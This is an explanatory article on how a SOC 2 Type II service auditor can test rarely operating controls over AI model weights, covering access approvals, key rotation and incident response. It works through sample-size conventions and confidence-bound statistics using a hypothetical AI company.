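# Testing rarely used controls over AI model weights in a SOC 2 Type II examination

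## Type II examinations and rarely used controls over model weights

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination, an independent accounting firm, known as the service auditor, reviews the controls that a company uses to protect the systems behind its services. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body in the United States, writes the rules. The service auditor examines the evidence and signs an opinion, and the company passes the resulting report to its customers. Pierce (2026), in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, says that customers ask most online software companies and data centres for this report during a sale.

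AI developers sell to the same customers, but they also hold an unusual asset: model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. It estimated that someone who already has a model's weights can run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words).

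Some controls that protect model weights operate continuously. Others, such as the approval required before someone copies the weights or the response to a break-in, operate a few times a year or never. To test whether a control worked over a period, an auditor normally examines occasions when it operated. If there were only a few such occasions, or none, it is much less clear what the auditor can conclude.

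### What the service auditor examines

The yardstick is the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). An examination can cover any of the five categories in that title. Under each criterion the AICPA lists "points of focus", which are characteristics that companies and auditors may consider but need not address one by one. A revision in late 2022 changed some points of focus and left the criteria themselves alone, according to Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. Six criteria bear most directly on access to weights and on incidents:

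- CC6.1: the company puts access security (software, infrastructure and architecture) around its protected information assets.
- CC6.2: it registers and authorises users before giving them credentials, and removes the credentials when the authorisation ends.
- CC6.3: it grants, changes and removes access by role, with regard to least privilege (no more access than the job needs) and segregation of duties (no one person controls every step).
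- CC7.3: it evaluates security events to decide whether any of them caused, or could cause, a failure to meet its objectives. An event of that sort is a security incident.
- CC7.4: it responds to incidents under a defined programme, so as to understand, contain, remedy and communicate them.
- CC7.5: it works out and carries through the recovery from incidents.

None of the six criteria mentions model weights. They apply to weights as "protected information assets", and the AICPA names trade secrets and intellectual property as information the confidentiality category can cover. But a company has to satisfy the criteria only so far as its own objectives require. In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's commitments to customers and the system requirements that follow from those commitments, laws or industry guidelines. A developer could promise its customers a great deal about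 their data and nothing about its weights, in which case its examination might reveal little about who can copy the model.

In a Type I SOC 2 examination, the service auditor gives an opinion on the company's description of its system and on the design of its controls. A Type II examination (the AICPA writes "type 2") adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period, usually three to twelve months. The Type II report also describes each test and its result. The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) has four parts: management's assertion that its controls worked, the system description, the auditor's report, and the tests of controls with their results.

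Operating effectiveness means that competent people, or a system, applied a control consistently and as designed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* (2022) distinguishes this from suitability of design, which is whether the control would achieve its purpose if people operated it as intended. The distinction matters for rarely used controls because a Type II examination covers operation as well as design. If a company requires two people to approve every copy of its weights and nobody asks for a copy all year, an auditor can judge the rule's design but has no operation to test.

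The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of assurance. The term applies to both the audit and the controls. minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* covers a company that analyses the productivity of software engineers. The service auditor, CBIZ CPAs, planned its work to obtain reasonable assurance about the controls, and the controls had to provide reasonable assurance that minware met its commitments. Even with a favourable opinion, the auditor may have missed a failure, or a control that works as designed may still let something through. In its report, the auditor lists human error and circumvention among the inherent limitations of any control system, and warns that conclusions about one period may not hold in the next because conditions may change or compliance may deteriorate.

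These standards may change. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA published drafts of revised attestation standards in February and March 2026. Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* gives an effective date of 15 June 2029 or later, with earlier adoption permitted, so the existing standards will still apply to most examinations for some years.

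### Sorting weight-protection controls by how often they operate

Sorting controls by what makes them operate helps with testing. A continuous, automated control runs all the time or at every transaction, without a human decision. A scheduled control runs at fixed intervals, such as a quarterly review of access rights. An event-driven control operates only when something triggers it, such as a request or an intrusion. A company can predict how often its scheduled controls will operate in a six-month period, but not how often its event-driven controls will.

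RAND's 2024 report is the usual starting point for controls over weights. It describes five security levels, from a system that can likely stop amateurs (level 1) to one that might plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5), which RAND judged out of reach at the time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) builds on these levels to protect research know-how. It notes that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, while know-how is spread through code, conversations and people's memories. Centralising the weights helps an auditor somewhat, because a small number of servers can record who accessed the files.

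Anthropic has published a fairly specific account of its controls. When it activated its ASL-3 protections (a tier of safeguards in its own safety policy) in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include two-party authorisation for access to weights, stricter procedures for changing systems, and a rule that staff computers can run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the computing environment that holds the weights. Frontier weights can run to terabytes, so this limit slows theft. At ten megabytes a second, one terabyte takes about 28 hours to get out. Anthropic's accompanying report acknowledged that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

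The table places the main controls in the scheme. The classification by trigger in the third column does not come from the named organisations.

| Control | Published example | How often it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Log of access to weights | RAND, level 1; logging of all sensitive interactions at level 2 | Continuous |
| Limit on the rate of outgoing data | Anthropic; enforced by hardware in RAND, level 4 | Continuous |
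| Key rotation (replacing a cryptographic key with a new one) | RAND, level 2, for keeping keys in a management system | Scheduled, or event-driven after a suspected compromise |
| Approval by two people of privileged weight access | Anthropic; multiparty authorisation in RAND, level 3 | Event-driven |
| Emergency access | See below | Event-driven |
| Incident response | RAND, level 1 in basic form; funded rapid response at level 2 | Event-driven |

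Privileged weight access here means permission for a person to read, copy or move the weights directly, outside the normal serving system. Emergency access, also called break-glass access, bypasses normal approval in a crisis and is reviewed afterwards. The 2020 points of focus under CC6.1 to CC6.3 do not name emergency access. The closest is a point under CC8.1, the change management criterion, about making urgent changes to systems. RAND's level 5 calls for an irrecoverable key policy, with no alternative way in and no means of retrieving a lost key. That would leave little room for a break-glass procedure, at least one that depends on a spare key.

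The AICPA's point of focus on encryption keys covers their generation, storage, use and destruction, but does not mention rotation, which means replacing them on a schedule. Companies still rotate keys; minware, for example, lists an Amazon tool for managing and rotating its secrets and keys.

Several controls belong in more than one row of such a table because their parts operate at different frequencies. Two people decide on an access request only when someone makes one, but the software that refuses requests with a single approval is always in force. Incident handling also has parts that differ in this way. Under CC7.3 the company evaluates security events, and a large company may have many of these in a week. CC7.4 applies only once the company has identified an incident. A period without incidents can therefore give an auditor many evaluations to test but no incident responses.

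It is unclear how common these controls are across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to securing weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. Some stronger measures are still proposals. For example, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for protecting weights in hardware, which would add another continuous control.

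Better security can also leave the auditor with less to test. RAND recommended cutting the number of people authorised to access weights, but its experts disagreed about how far to go. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A company that takes the strict view will probably grant privileged access less often, leaving the auditor fewer grants to examine. A short list of approvals may therefore be a sign of good design, even though it makes operating effectiveness harder to show.

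Publicly known incidents are even rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The two statements are compatible if a leak doesn't count as a theft. Either way, most developers will have had little or no occasion to use a response plan for stolen weights.

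### What outsiders can see

Full SOC 2 reports generally go only to customers and a few other parties. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* announces a Type II report for the period from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, covering security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, and offers it to customers with active accounts. The public can learn the period and categories from this announcement, but not which controls the auditor tested.

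The restriction is ordinary practice. The auditor's report on minware limits its intended readers to the company, its customers and prospective customers, certain business partners and their advisers, and regulators, all of whom should know enough about the service and its controls to interpret the results. A SOC 3 report contains an opinion on operating effectiveness but omits the detailed tests and results, so publishing one would not tell outsiders how an auditor dealt with a control that had operated twice.

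Anthropic says in its public account that it requires two parties to authorise access to model weights, but it does not say there whether a service auditor tested that requirement, on how many grants of access, or with what result. The same is true of any developer that describes its controls publicly but shares its SOC 2 report privately. The rest of the argument therefore uses a hypothetical case.

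### A hypothetical company

Take a hypothetical AI company that trains its own model and sells access to it over the internet. It keeps the weights encrypted on a small number of servers, and a single root key protects the other keys. Two people must approve any grant of privileged weight access. The company commissions a Type II examination covering six months, the same length as the period of OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025. Its records for the period show the following:

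| Recorded event | Number in six months | Kind of control | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals of privileged weight access | 4 | Event-driven | CC6.2, CC6.3 |
| Rotations of the root key | 1 | Scheduled | CC6.1 |
| Declared incidents | 0 | Event-driven | CC7.4, CC7.5 |
| Automated reads of weights by the serving system | 40,000 | Continuous | CC6.1 |

The serving system reads the weights about 220 times a day, and the company approves privileged access for a person roughly once every six and a half weeks. These counts are a poor guide to the risk, because an ordinary read loads the model onto a machine that answers customers' requests, whereas a single grant of privileged access may let someone steal the whole file.

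The auditor can read all four approvals, but these may not cover the whole population, meaning every occasion on which the control operated or should have operated. The population here consists of grants of access, and a grant that nobody approved would leave no approval to read. Even if all four files are in order, the auditor would still have to judge how much they show about the control over the whole six months.

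The single rotation meets the schedule if the company's policy requires one every six months, but not if it requires one every three months. If it meets the schedule, the auditor has only one operation of the control to examine and must decide how much evidence a single success provides.

A count of zero incidents could mean that nothing happened, that something happened and nobody noticed, or that somebody noticed and did not declare it. The auditor also has to address in the report a response procedure that did not operate.

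The auditor has 40,000 reads to check, but they all come from one system. If the same access rule governed every read, checking another thousand may add very little to checking the rule itself. The auditor would then want to know whether the rule stayed the same for the whole six months, and whether the weights could be read by a route the log does not cover.

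## Audit rules and firm practice on sample sizes

The binding standards require the hypothetical company's auditor to gather enough evidence to support the opinion, but leave the auditor to judge how many of the four approvals to read. In practice, auditors take their sample sizes from an AICPA guide to sampling and from tables that accounting firms have built on it. These tables suit scheduled controls better than event-driven ones.

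### Binding standards and non-binding guides

Linford & Co, an accounting firm that specialises in SOC examinations, says that sections AT-C 105 and AT-C 205 of the AICPA's attestation standards govern SOC 2. AT-C 105 covers all attestation work, and AT-C 205 covers examinations. According to *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, the auditor's objectives are to obtain reasonable assurance that the subject matter is free from material misstatement, give a written opinion, and make any further communications the standards require. The AICPA has since redrafted the section as "Assertion-Based Examination Engagements". *Expanding Options for Providing Attestation Services* (Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich) reports that the new version applies to reports dated on or after 15 June 2022.

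These objectives do not include a sample size. Unified Compliance's *Determine if the audit assertion's in scope controls are reasonable*, a collection of extracts from audit texts, includes part of an older version of AT-C 205. Under that passage, the auditor determines whether the tests performed provide an appropriate basis for relying on the controls. Because there is no quota, an auditor who read one approval out of four would have to explain why one was enough.

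The AICPA is more specific about the kind of test than about the sample size. AT-C 320, its standard for the related SOC 1 examination of controls that affect customers' financial reporting, requires auditors to combine inquiry (questions to staff) with other procedures such as inspection, observation or reperformance. Linford & Co applies the same principle to SOC 2, saying that no criterion should rest on inquiry alone. If the hypothetical company's head of infrastructure says that two people approved each grant of access, the auditor still has to see the records.

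In reperformance, the auditor carries out the control independently and compares the results. Linford & Co counts it among the strongest methods, but it suits calculations better than decisions, because an auditor can recompute a total but can't remake a decision from March about whether an engineer needed the weights. For the four approvals, the auditor will probably rely mainly on inspecting the records and questioning the approvers.

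The AICPA explains how to apply the standards in a separate guide, *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). The AICPA calls the guide "authoritative", while the accounting firm Baker Tilly describes it as interpretive guidance in *What AICPA's latest updates SOC 2 guidance means*. The two descriptions are compatible because the guide gives the AICPA's own reading of the standards, which contain the actual requirements.

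The guide's 2018 edition has separate headings for the nature, timing and extent of tests, according to the contents listed by the bookseller World of Books. Nature is the kind of procedure, timing is when the auditor performs it and which part of the period the evidence covers, and extent is how many operations the auditor examines. When a control is rarely used, its few operations limit the extent of testing. To get more evidence, the auditor has to test each operation more thoroughly.

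The guide's October 2022 revision gives some help with this. The audit firm Schellman advises companies to expect more questions about review controls, in which a person examines something and decides whether it is acceptable. Auditors may ask who performed the review, what they considered, what would have led them to investigate further, and how they resolved any problems. An auditor could ask the same questions of the people who approved the four grants, or of whoever reviewed a use of emergency access afterwards, and could learn much more than from the two names on each approval form.

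For sample sizes, auditors turn to another AICPA guide, which covers audit sampling in general. Its chapter on tests of controls has only two paragraphs, 3.62 and 3.63, on small populations and infrequently operating controls. According to *Audit sampling* (2023), a review by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), no standard requires auditors to use the guide's approaches, but they have become the most common basis for large firms' methods.

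The AICPA defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of a population to draw conclusions about the whole. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has a similar definition in *AS 2315*, although that standard does not govern SOC 2. If the four approvals are the whole population and the hypothetical company's auditor reads them all, the auditor isn't sampling. There is then no sampling risk, which is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion than testing the whole population would.

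Linford & Co describes block sampling as selecting adjacent items, such as the five most recent events, and says it could include testing 100% of a population. Including 100% testing conflicts with the AICPA's definition of sampling, which the firm quotes, but this difference in terminology doesn't affect the evidence.

### Sample sizes by frequency

Firms usually base sample sizes on how often a control operates. The FRC compared the AICPA guide's suggestions with the minimum samples at seven large UK firms (PwC, Deloitte, KPMG, EY, Mazars, BDO and GT), but these figures come from audits of financial statements. For SOC work, Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* gives a range for monthly controls, and Linford & Co gives starting samples in its examples. The fullest list, which is also the least authoritative, comes from one practitioner's comment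 on *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?*, a support page for the audit software AuditAssistant.

| Control operates | Operations in a year | AICPA guide, as reported by FRC | Seven UK firms, from FRC | SOC firms | Practitioner, on AuditAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annually | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 | 1–3 | – | 2 |
| Monthly | 12 | 2–4 | 2–4 | Wolf & Company: 2–4; Linford & Co: 3 | 2–4 |
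| Weekly | 52 | 5–9 | 4–11 | – | 10 |
| Daily | About 250 | – | – | – | 20–40 |
| Many times a day | Over 250 | – | 10–60 | Linford & Co: 25 to start | 25–60 |

Sample sizes are similar for monthly controls but differ more for controls that operate more often. The practitioner's sample of 10 for a weekly control is above the AICPA's range but within the UK firms' range. For controls that operate many times a day, one firm's sample may be six times another's. The FRC says firms seldom use the smallest or largest samples. They use the smallest when the control carries little risk and the auditor needs little assurance from it, and the largest in special cases, such as when the auditor plans to test only one control over a particular statement in the accounts.

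Sample sizes grow much more slowly than populations. A sample of two covers half of a quarterly control's operations in a year, a sample of three covers a quarter of a monthly control's, and a sample of 10 covers about 19% of a weekly control's. Auditors therefore test the largest share of a rare control's operations but the fewest items. The next section uses statistics to examine how much a few items can establish.

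The practitioner's table assumes a full year. Over the hypothetical company's six months, a quarterly access review would operate twice, so a sample of two would cover every operation. A monthly control would operate six times. If the auditor still tested the usual two to four items, the sample would cover one-third to two-thirds of the operations, twice the share for a full year.

The four approvals of privileged weight access have no set frequency, so the auditor has to choose which row of the AICPA table to use. A quarterly control also operates four times a year, and the AICPA suggests testing two items for it. But four approvals in six months is a rate of eight a year, which falls between quarterly and monthly and would put the sample at two to four items. Neither choice is obviously right, because the table is a convention for scheduled controls.

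The auditor has good reason to read all four approval records. Linford & Co names three factors in choosing a sample size: the population, the risk of the control, and the acceptable number of deviations. It also tells auditors to consider the impact if a control fails, which for weight access could be a theft that the company cannot undo. A sample of two might be enough under a firm's sample-size table, but it would save the auditor perhaps an afternoon and leave half of the grants unread.

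For the other entries in the company's records, the table is either trivial or misleading. The root key was rotated once, so the table calls for a sample of one. The 40,000 automated reads fall in the bottom row, where a sample of 25 to 60 would cover 0.06% to 0.15% of them. But those sample sizes suit controls performed by people, who might make a mistake on any occasion. Auditors often test an automated control by examining a single instance.

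### Why large firms reach different numbers

The best evidence on how firms arrive at their tables comes from audits of financial statements. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) sent open-ended questions to national-office sampling experts at the Big 4 and two other international firms. They asked about policies and did not examine completed audits.

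The firms calculated sample sizes from the confidence level, the number of deviations the auditor expected to find, and the tolerable deviation rate. The confidence level is roughly how sure the auditor wants to be that the control is good enough. A deviation is a case where staff or systems did not apply the control as designed. The tolerable deviation rate is the highest rate of deviations at which the auditor would still call the control effective.

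Of the five firms that gave figures, most used a confidence level of 90% or 90–95%, and one gave a range of 60–90%. They generally planned for no deviations, with tolerable deviation rates from 5% to 10%. Christensen and colleagues calculated the sample sizes these inputs imply at 90% confidence or more. An auditor needs 22 items for 90% confidence with a tolerable rate of 10%, and 59 for 95% confidence with a tolerable rate of 5%. Two firms could therefore test the same control and find no deviations, yet have quite different amounts of evidence.

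Even the smaller sample is more than five times the number of approvals at the hypothetical company. At eight approvals a year, the company would need nearly three years to reach 22, and by then it might have changed its approval process or trained several new models. The small samples for quarterly and monthly controls do not meet the same statistical standard as samples of 22 to 59.

For its November 2023 review, the FRC compared the seven firms' methodologies, guidance and tools, held discussions with the firms, and read selected working papers from eight inspections. Three firms based their control sample sizes mainly on the AICPA guide, three combined the guide with another statistical model, and one did not use a statistical model. The FRC nevertheless estimated that, at 90% confidence, the firms accepted broadly similar maximum deviation rates for frequent controls.

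Much of the remaining difference came from judgement, because the firms classified risk differently and wanted different amounts of assurance from the same kind of control. Two firms let audit teams raise a sample above the minimum if they had concerns about a control, but did not accept low risk as a reason to go below it. Three firms listed reasons for a larger sample, such as weaknesses in the company's wider control environment, though not every firm told its teams how many items to add. For weight access, where the possible loss is large and the population is tiny, this discretion probably matters more than the minimum in the table.

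The FRC found no significant deficiencies in how the methods met the sampling standard. It was more critical of how auditors recorded their reasons. In the inspections it examined, teams often relied on assurance from other work with little or no explanation, and some tested too few items as a result. Some firms also struggled at first to explain how their tables derived from statistical models, often because they had developed the tables long ago, sometimes decades earlier. The review relied mainly on the firms' documents and answers, and it did not assess the quality of the audits.

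Firms also differ in how they pick the items. Simple random selection gives every item the same chance of being chosen. Systematic selection takes items at a fixed interval; to choose 25 from a population of 250, for example, the auditor takes every tenth item. In haphazard selection, the auditor picks without a random number generator and tries to avoid bias. Wolf & Company says its selections are random, while Linford & Co also accepts haphazard ones. Five of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed haphazard selection, and only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate. Christensen and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors struggle to avoid bias in haphazard selection.

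Selection bias can matter a lot in a small population. If the auditor reads two of the four approvals and happens to pick the two with the tidiest records, the others could be an urgent late-night request and a grant to a contractor. Reading all four removes the selection bias.

None of this research measured SOC 2 examinations, but it is still relevant because Linford & Co says its own SOC tables follow the AICPA sampling guide, which most of the large firms also used. The amount of other evidence available to the auditor is less comparable, and this matters most when a control fails its test.

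### When a test finds a deviation

In one of Linford & Co's two examples, the auditor tests whether all 389 employees of a company attend security awareness training. The firm's table for populations of 250 or more is designed for a confidence level of at least 90%. Expecting no deviations, the auditor selects 25 people. If one of them did not attend, the auditor expands the sample to 40, and after a second deviation, to 60. If there is a third, the auditor stops testing and concludes that the control is not operating effectively.

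The control can therefore pass with two deviations among 60 people, a rate of 3.3%. Each expansion gives the control another chance to pass, which affects how much confidence the result deserves. In the UK, the FRC found two firms that let teams plan for one deviation in a frequent control by testing a sample of 40 instead of 25. Those teams choose the larger sample before testing starts, whereas the auditor in Linford & Co's example moves from 25 to 40 only after finding a deviation.

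In the other example, a manager has to review a monthly reconciliation. The auditor picks three months out of twelve. Linford & Co treats any deviation as a failure of the control because the population is smaller.

The treatment of a single mistake therefore depends on the size of the population. An auditor who finds one untrained employee tests 15 more people, but one unreviewed month fails the control, even though the auditor could have examined the nine remaining months. If all nine were in order, the deviation rate for the year would be one in twelve, or 8.3%, which is below the 10% that some firms in the survey tolerated for frequent controls. The strict rule is still a reasonable convention, because a control that people perform only twelve times a year leaves little room for error, and a random sample of three months would miss a single bad month three times out of four.

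At the hypothetical company, one improper approval out of four would be a deviation rate of 25%, and an auditor who had read all four could not enlarge the sample. The control would fail under Linford & Co's approach to small populations, and a more lenient result would be hard to justify if the improper approval let someone copy the weights.

Not all large firms expand a sample after finding a deviation, even when they can. Two respondents told Christensen and colleagues that an auditor could double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations appeared. Another said its teams typically do not expand the sample because they are likely to keep finding deviations. The firms' other options were to test a compensating control (another control that addresses the same risk) or to conclude the original control was ineffective and change the rest of the audit.

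That last option works in a financial audit because the opinion is on the accounts. If the control over invoices fails, the auditor can check more invoices directly and may still reach a favourable opinion. In a SOC 2 examination, the opinion is on the controls themselves, so there are no account balances to check instead. An auditor could search the access log for signs that somebody misused improperly granted access, but even if there were none, the approval control would still have failed for that grant.

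A compensating control helps only if it covers the same risk. A limit on the rate of outgoing data, for example, would not show that two people had approved each grant of access. The auditor might still give the limit some weight when judging whether the company met the criterion as a whole. The AICPA directs auditors to evaluate controls together when they are suitably designed only in combination, according to extracts from its SOC 2 guide collected by Unified Compliance.

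### The length and timing of the period

The length of the examination period determines how many operations of a control there are to test. The AICPA sets no fixed minimum, but three months is a common minimum in practice. A young company may prefer a short period because it gets a report sooner, but a rarely used control is then less likely to operate during the period.

Suppose the company rotates its root key once a year, on 1 September, and a three-month examination period begins on a random date. The period will include the rotation only if it starts within the three months before 1 September, a chance of one in four. The chance rises to one in two for a six-month period, and a full-year period is certain to include it. The table also shows the number of approvals the hypothetical company would expect at its present pace.

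| Length of period | Chance of including an annual rotation | Expected approvals of weight access |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 2 |
| 6 months | 50% | 4 |
| 12 months | 100% | 8 |

A longer examination period helps much more with testing annual controls than event-driven ones, where it helps only moderately. Eight approvals are still fewer than the twelve times a monthly control operates in a year, and even a twelve-month period may include no incidents with which to test incident response.

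Companies choose their examination periods deliberately. One that rotates its key every September can pick a period that includes September, or move the rotation into the period. That gives the auditor a rotation to test, though staff who know the auditor will look at it may take more care than usual. Choosing dates to leave out a month in which something went wrong would be more troubling.

A company may also ask to change the period after the examination has begun. The SOC 2 guide covers such requests, and in a 2022 extract collected by Unified Compliance, the AICPA says the auditor should consider the additional evidence from the extended or modified period when forming an opinion. If a company adds two months to include a key rotation, the auditor should therefore also consider evidence about everything else that happened in those months.

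Evidence from before the examination period generally cannot show that a control operated during it. For example, if the company last rotated a key in the previous year, the record of that rotation does not show that the control operated in the current period. People may have left since then, and the company may have changed its key-management system.

The 2022 guide qualifies this for periodic controls. Moss Adams' *AICPA Releases Updated SOC 2 Guide* (2022) reports that the AICPA included guidance on controls that did not need to operate during the period and on the relevance of controls that operated before it. The extracts in Unified Compliance list some of the factors the auditor considers, including whether changes to the system, or the design of related controls, might make the periodic control less effective in the current period, and whether the control operates often enough to provide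 reasonable assurance.

The guidance seems sensible for an annual key rotation. If the company rotated the key a month before the period began, the new key was in use throughout the period, and the rotation is relevant to whether the company had designed and implemented the control. The case for applying the guidance to access approvals is much weaker, because a proper approval last year provides almost no evidence about a grant this year, which involves a different request and perhaps different people.

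In US public-company audits under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor's opinion on internal control over financial reporting refers to a single date, the end of the company's financial year. A company that finds a faulty control in spring can repair it and may still have an effective control at year-end. In a Type II examination, the spring failure still falls within the period examined, so sample sizes from public-company work do not serve quite the same purpose.

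OpenAI recently lengthened its reporting period from six months to twelve. One report covers the first half of 2025, and the next covers July 2025 to June 2026. If OpenAI had a control that operated once a year, on a date unrelated to its reporting calendar, the first period would have had an even chance of including it and the second would be certain to. There is no gap between the periods, so any grant of access or key rotation in those eighteen months falls within one of the two reports.

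## What statistics can infer from few or no events

An auditor who reads 25 approvals and finds nothing wrong has observed a deviation rate of zero. The true rate could still be higher, because a control that fails occasionally will often pass a small number of tests. Statistically, the true rate after 25 clean items could plausibly be as high as about 9%, which many large firms would tolerate. After the hypothetical company's four approvals, it could be around 50%.

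### The upper limit after a clean test

Let p be the chance that a control fails on any one occasion. If the occasions are independent and p stays the same, the chance that the control works n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. For example, a control that fails one time in ten has a 66% chance of working four times in a row (0.9^4 = 0.656), so four clean tests would not be surprising even for a control that unreliable.

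The upper limit is the highest deviation rate still compatible with the test result at a stated confidence level. If the confidence level is 1 − α, then α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The limit is the value of p at which a completely clean result has a probability of exactly α:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 25 items tested without deviations, the upper limit on the deviation rate is 8.8% at 90% confidence. This is 1 minus the twenty-fifth root of α, where α is 0.1 and the root is 0.912. The AICPA's tables, reprinted by McGraw Hill, also give 8.8% at 90% confidence, and they give 11.3% at 95%.

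| Clean items | Upper limit at 90% confidence | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 68% | 78% |
| 4 | 44% | 53% |
| 8 | 25% | 31% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

A limit of 8.8% means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in ten samples of 25 would contain no deviations. It is easy to misread this as a 90% chance that the true rate is below 8.8%.

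Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation, called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no deaths, or even no complications, in more than 30 operations. They divide three by the number of operations to get the 95% upper limit. For 300 operations, this gives 1%, in line with the exact formula. For four approvals it gives 75%, compared with the exact 53%, and for a single key rotation it gives an impossible 300%. Auditors of rarely used controls therefore need the exact formula.

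At 95% confidence, the company's four clean approvals put an upper limit of 53% on the approval process's failure rate. A process that failed on half of all requests would still produce four clean approvals about 6% of the time, so the auditor cannot quite rule it out. For the single rotation of the root key, the upper limit is 95%, so the auditor can rule out only failure rates above that.

### What a 10% tolerable rate means for model weights

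The common sample of 25 comes from a tolerable deviation rate of about 10%. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), part of an audit guide from the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, gives an example with 90% confidence, a 10% tolerable rate and no expected exceptions. Its software gave a sample size of 23, which the inspector general rounded up to 25. The formula above gives 22 for the same inputs.

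Financial auditors regard 10% as a fairly relaxed standard. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor wants high assurance from the sample and plans to rely heavily on the control. It considers 10% or more reasonable when the auditor plans to rely less on the control, or also has evidence from interviews and observation. The AICPA's 1992 edition of *Audit Sampling* illustrated the choice with overlapping ranges: 2–7% for substantial reliance on a control, 6–12% for moderate reliance and 11–20% for little reliance.

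Financial auditors can tolerate such rates because a deviation does not always cause an error in the accounts. The PCAOB's example is a payment that lacks evidence of the required approval but is still valid and correctly recorded. When errors do occur, the auditor can also add up their amounts and compare the sum with the largest total error the accounts could contain without misleading anyone.

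The first of these reasons applies partly to model weights. If only one person approved a grant of access, the engineer who received it may still have been honest and needed it. At eight grants a year, a 10% deviation rate means an average of 0.8 improper grants a year and a 57% chance of at least one. If one improper grant in 50 led to a theft, the chance of a theft would be about 1.6% a year. But the one-in-50 figure is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it. It could be much too low, because someone who wants to steal the weights has a reason to look for ways around the approval process.

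The second reason hardly applies to model weights. Accounts may be substantially correct despite a few small errors, but a single complete copy of the weights is enough to run the model, so no amount of theft is tolerable in the way a small accounting error is.

The PCAOB allows auditors to accept the uncertainty of sampling if the cost of examining all the data justifies it when weighed against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Otherwise, auditors have to examine everything, which supports reading all four approvals instead of a sample.

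A tolerable deviation rate also isn't useful when there are only four approvals in the period. The actual rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so an auditor who sets a tolerable rate of 10% can't accept any deviations.

### Testing part of a small population

The zero-deviation formula treats the approvals as part of an endless series. If the auditor only wants to know about the items on a particular list, a different calculation applies. Suppose a list contains N items, D of them deviations, and the auditor tests n items chosen at random. The chance of missing every deviation is

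C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. With a single deviation, this simplifies to 1 − n/N, the share of the list that the auditor leaves untested.

| Operations in the period | Deviations | Operations tested | Chance of missing the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 1 | 25 | 99.94% |

If one of the company's 40,000 automated reads of its weights were unauthorised, a random sample of 25 would have a 0.06% chance of including it. A 50% chance would require a sample of 20,000. Widespread failures are much easier to find. A sample of 25 would have a 93% chance of including an unauthorised read if 10% of the reads were unauthorised, and a 22% chance if 1% were. Sampling can therefore show that an access rule often fails, but it is close to useless for finding one theft. For that, the company or the auditor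 would need to check every log entry by computer.

When a population is small, an auditor has to test a large share of it. The AICPA's 1992 guide gives an example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, an expected deviation rate of 1%, and a 5% risk of relying too much on the control. The required sample is 93 items for a population of 100,000, 64 for a population of 100, and 45 for a population of 50. An auditor applying that standard to a list of 50 approvals would therefore have to read 90% of them.

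In practice, auditors test far fewer. HUD's Office of Inspector General suggests testing at least five items for populations of 20 to 49. If 17 of 49 items were deviations, a random sample of five would still miss all of them about 11% of the time, so a sample with no deviations cannot rule out a deviation rate of 35% at 90% confidence. The suggested minimum therefore does not meet the statistical standard behind the sample of 25.

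Sampling leaves considerable room for error even when the list has only four approvals. Suppose the hypothetical company's auditor reads two and finds both in order. If the other two were improper, the auditor would have had a one-in-six chance of choosing the two good ones, so the result is compatible, at 90% confidence, with half of the period's approvals being improper. If the auditor reads three, there is still a 25% chance of missing a single improper one.

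### The period and the process

After reading all four approvals, the auditor can report a deviation rate of 0% for the period, but the formula gives an upper limit of 53%. Both figures are correct. The 0% means that two people approved every grant on the list between January and June, while the 53% concerns how reliably the company's process produces proper approvals.

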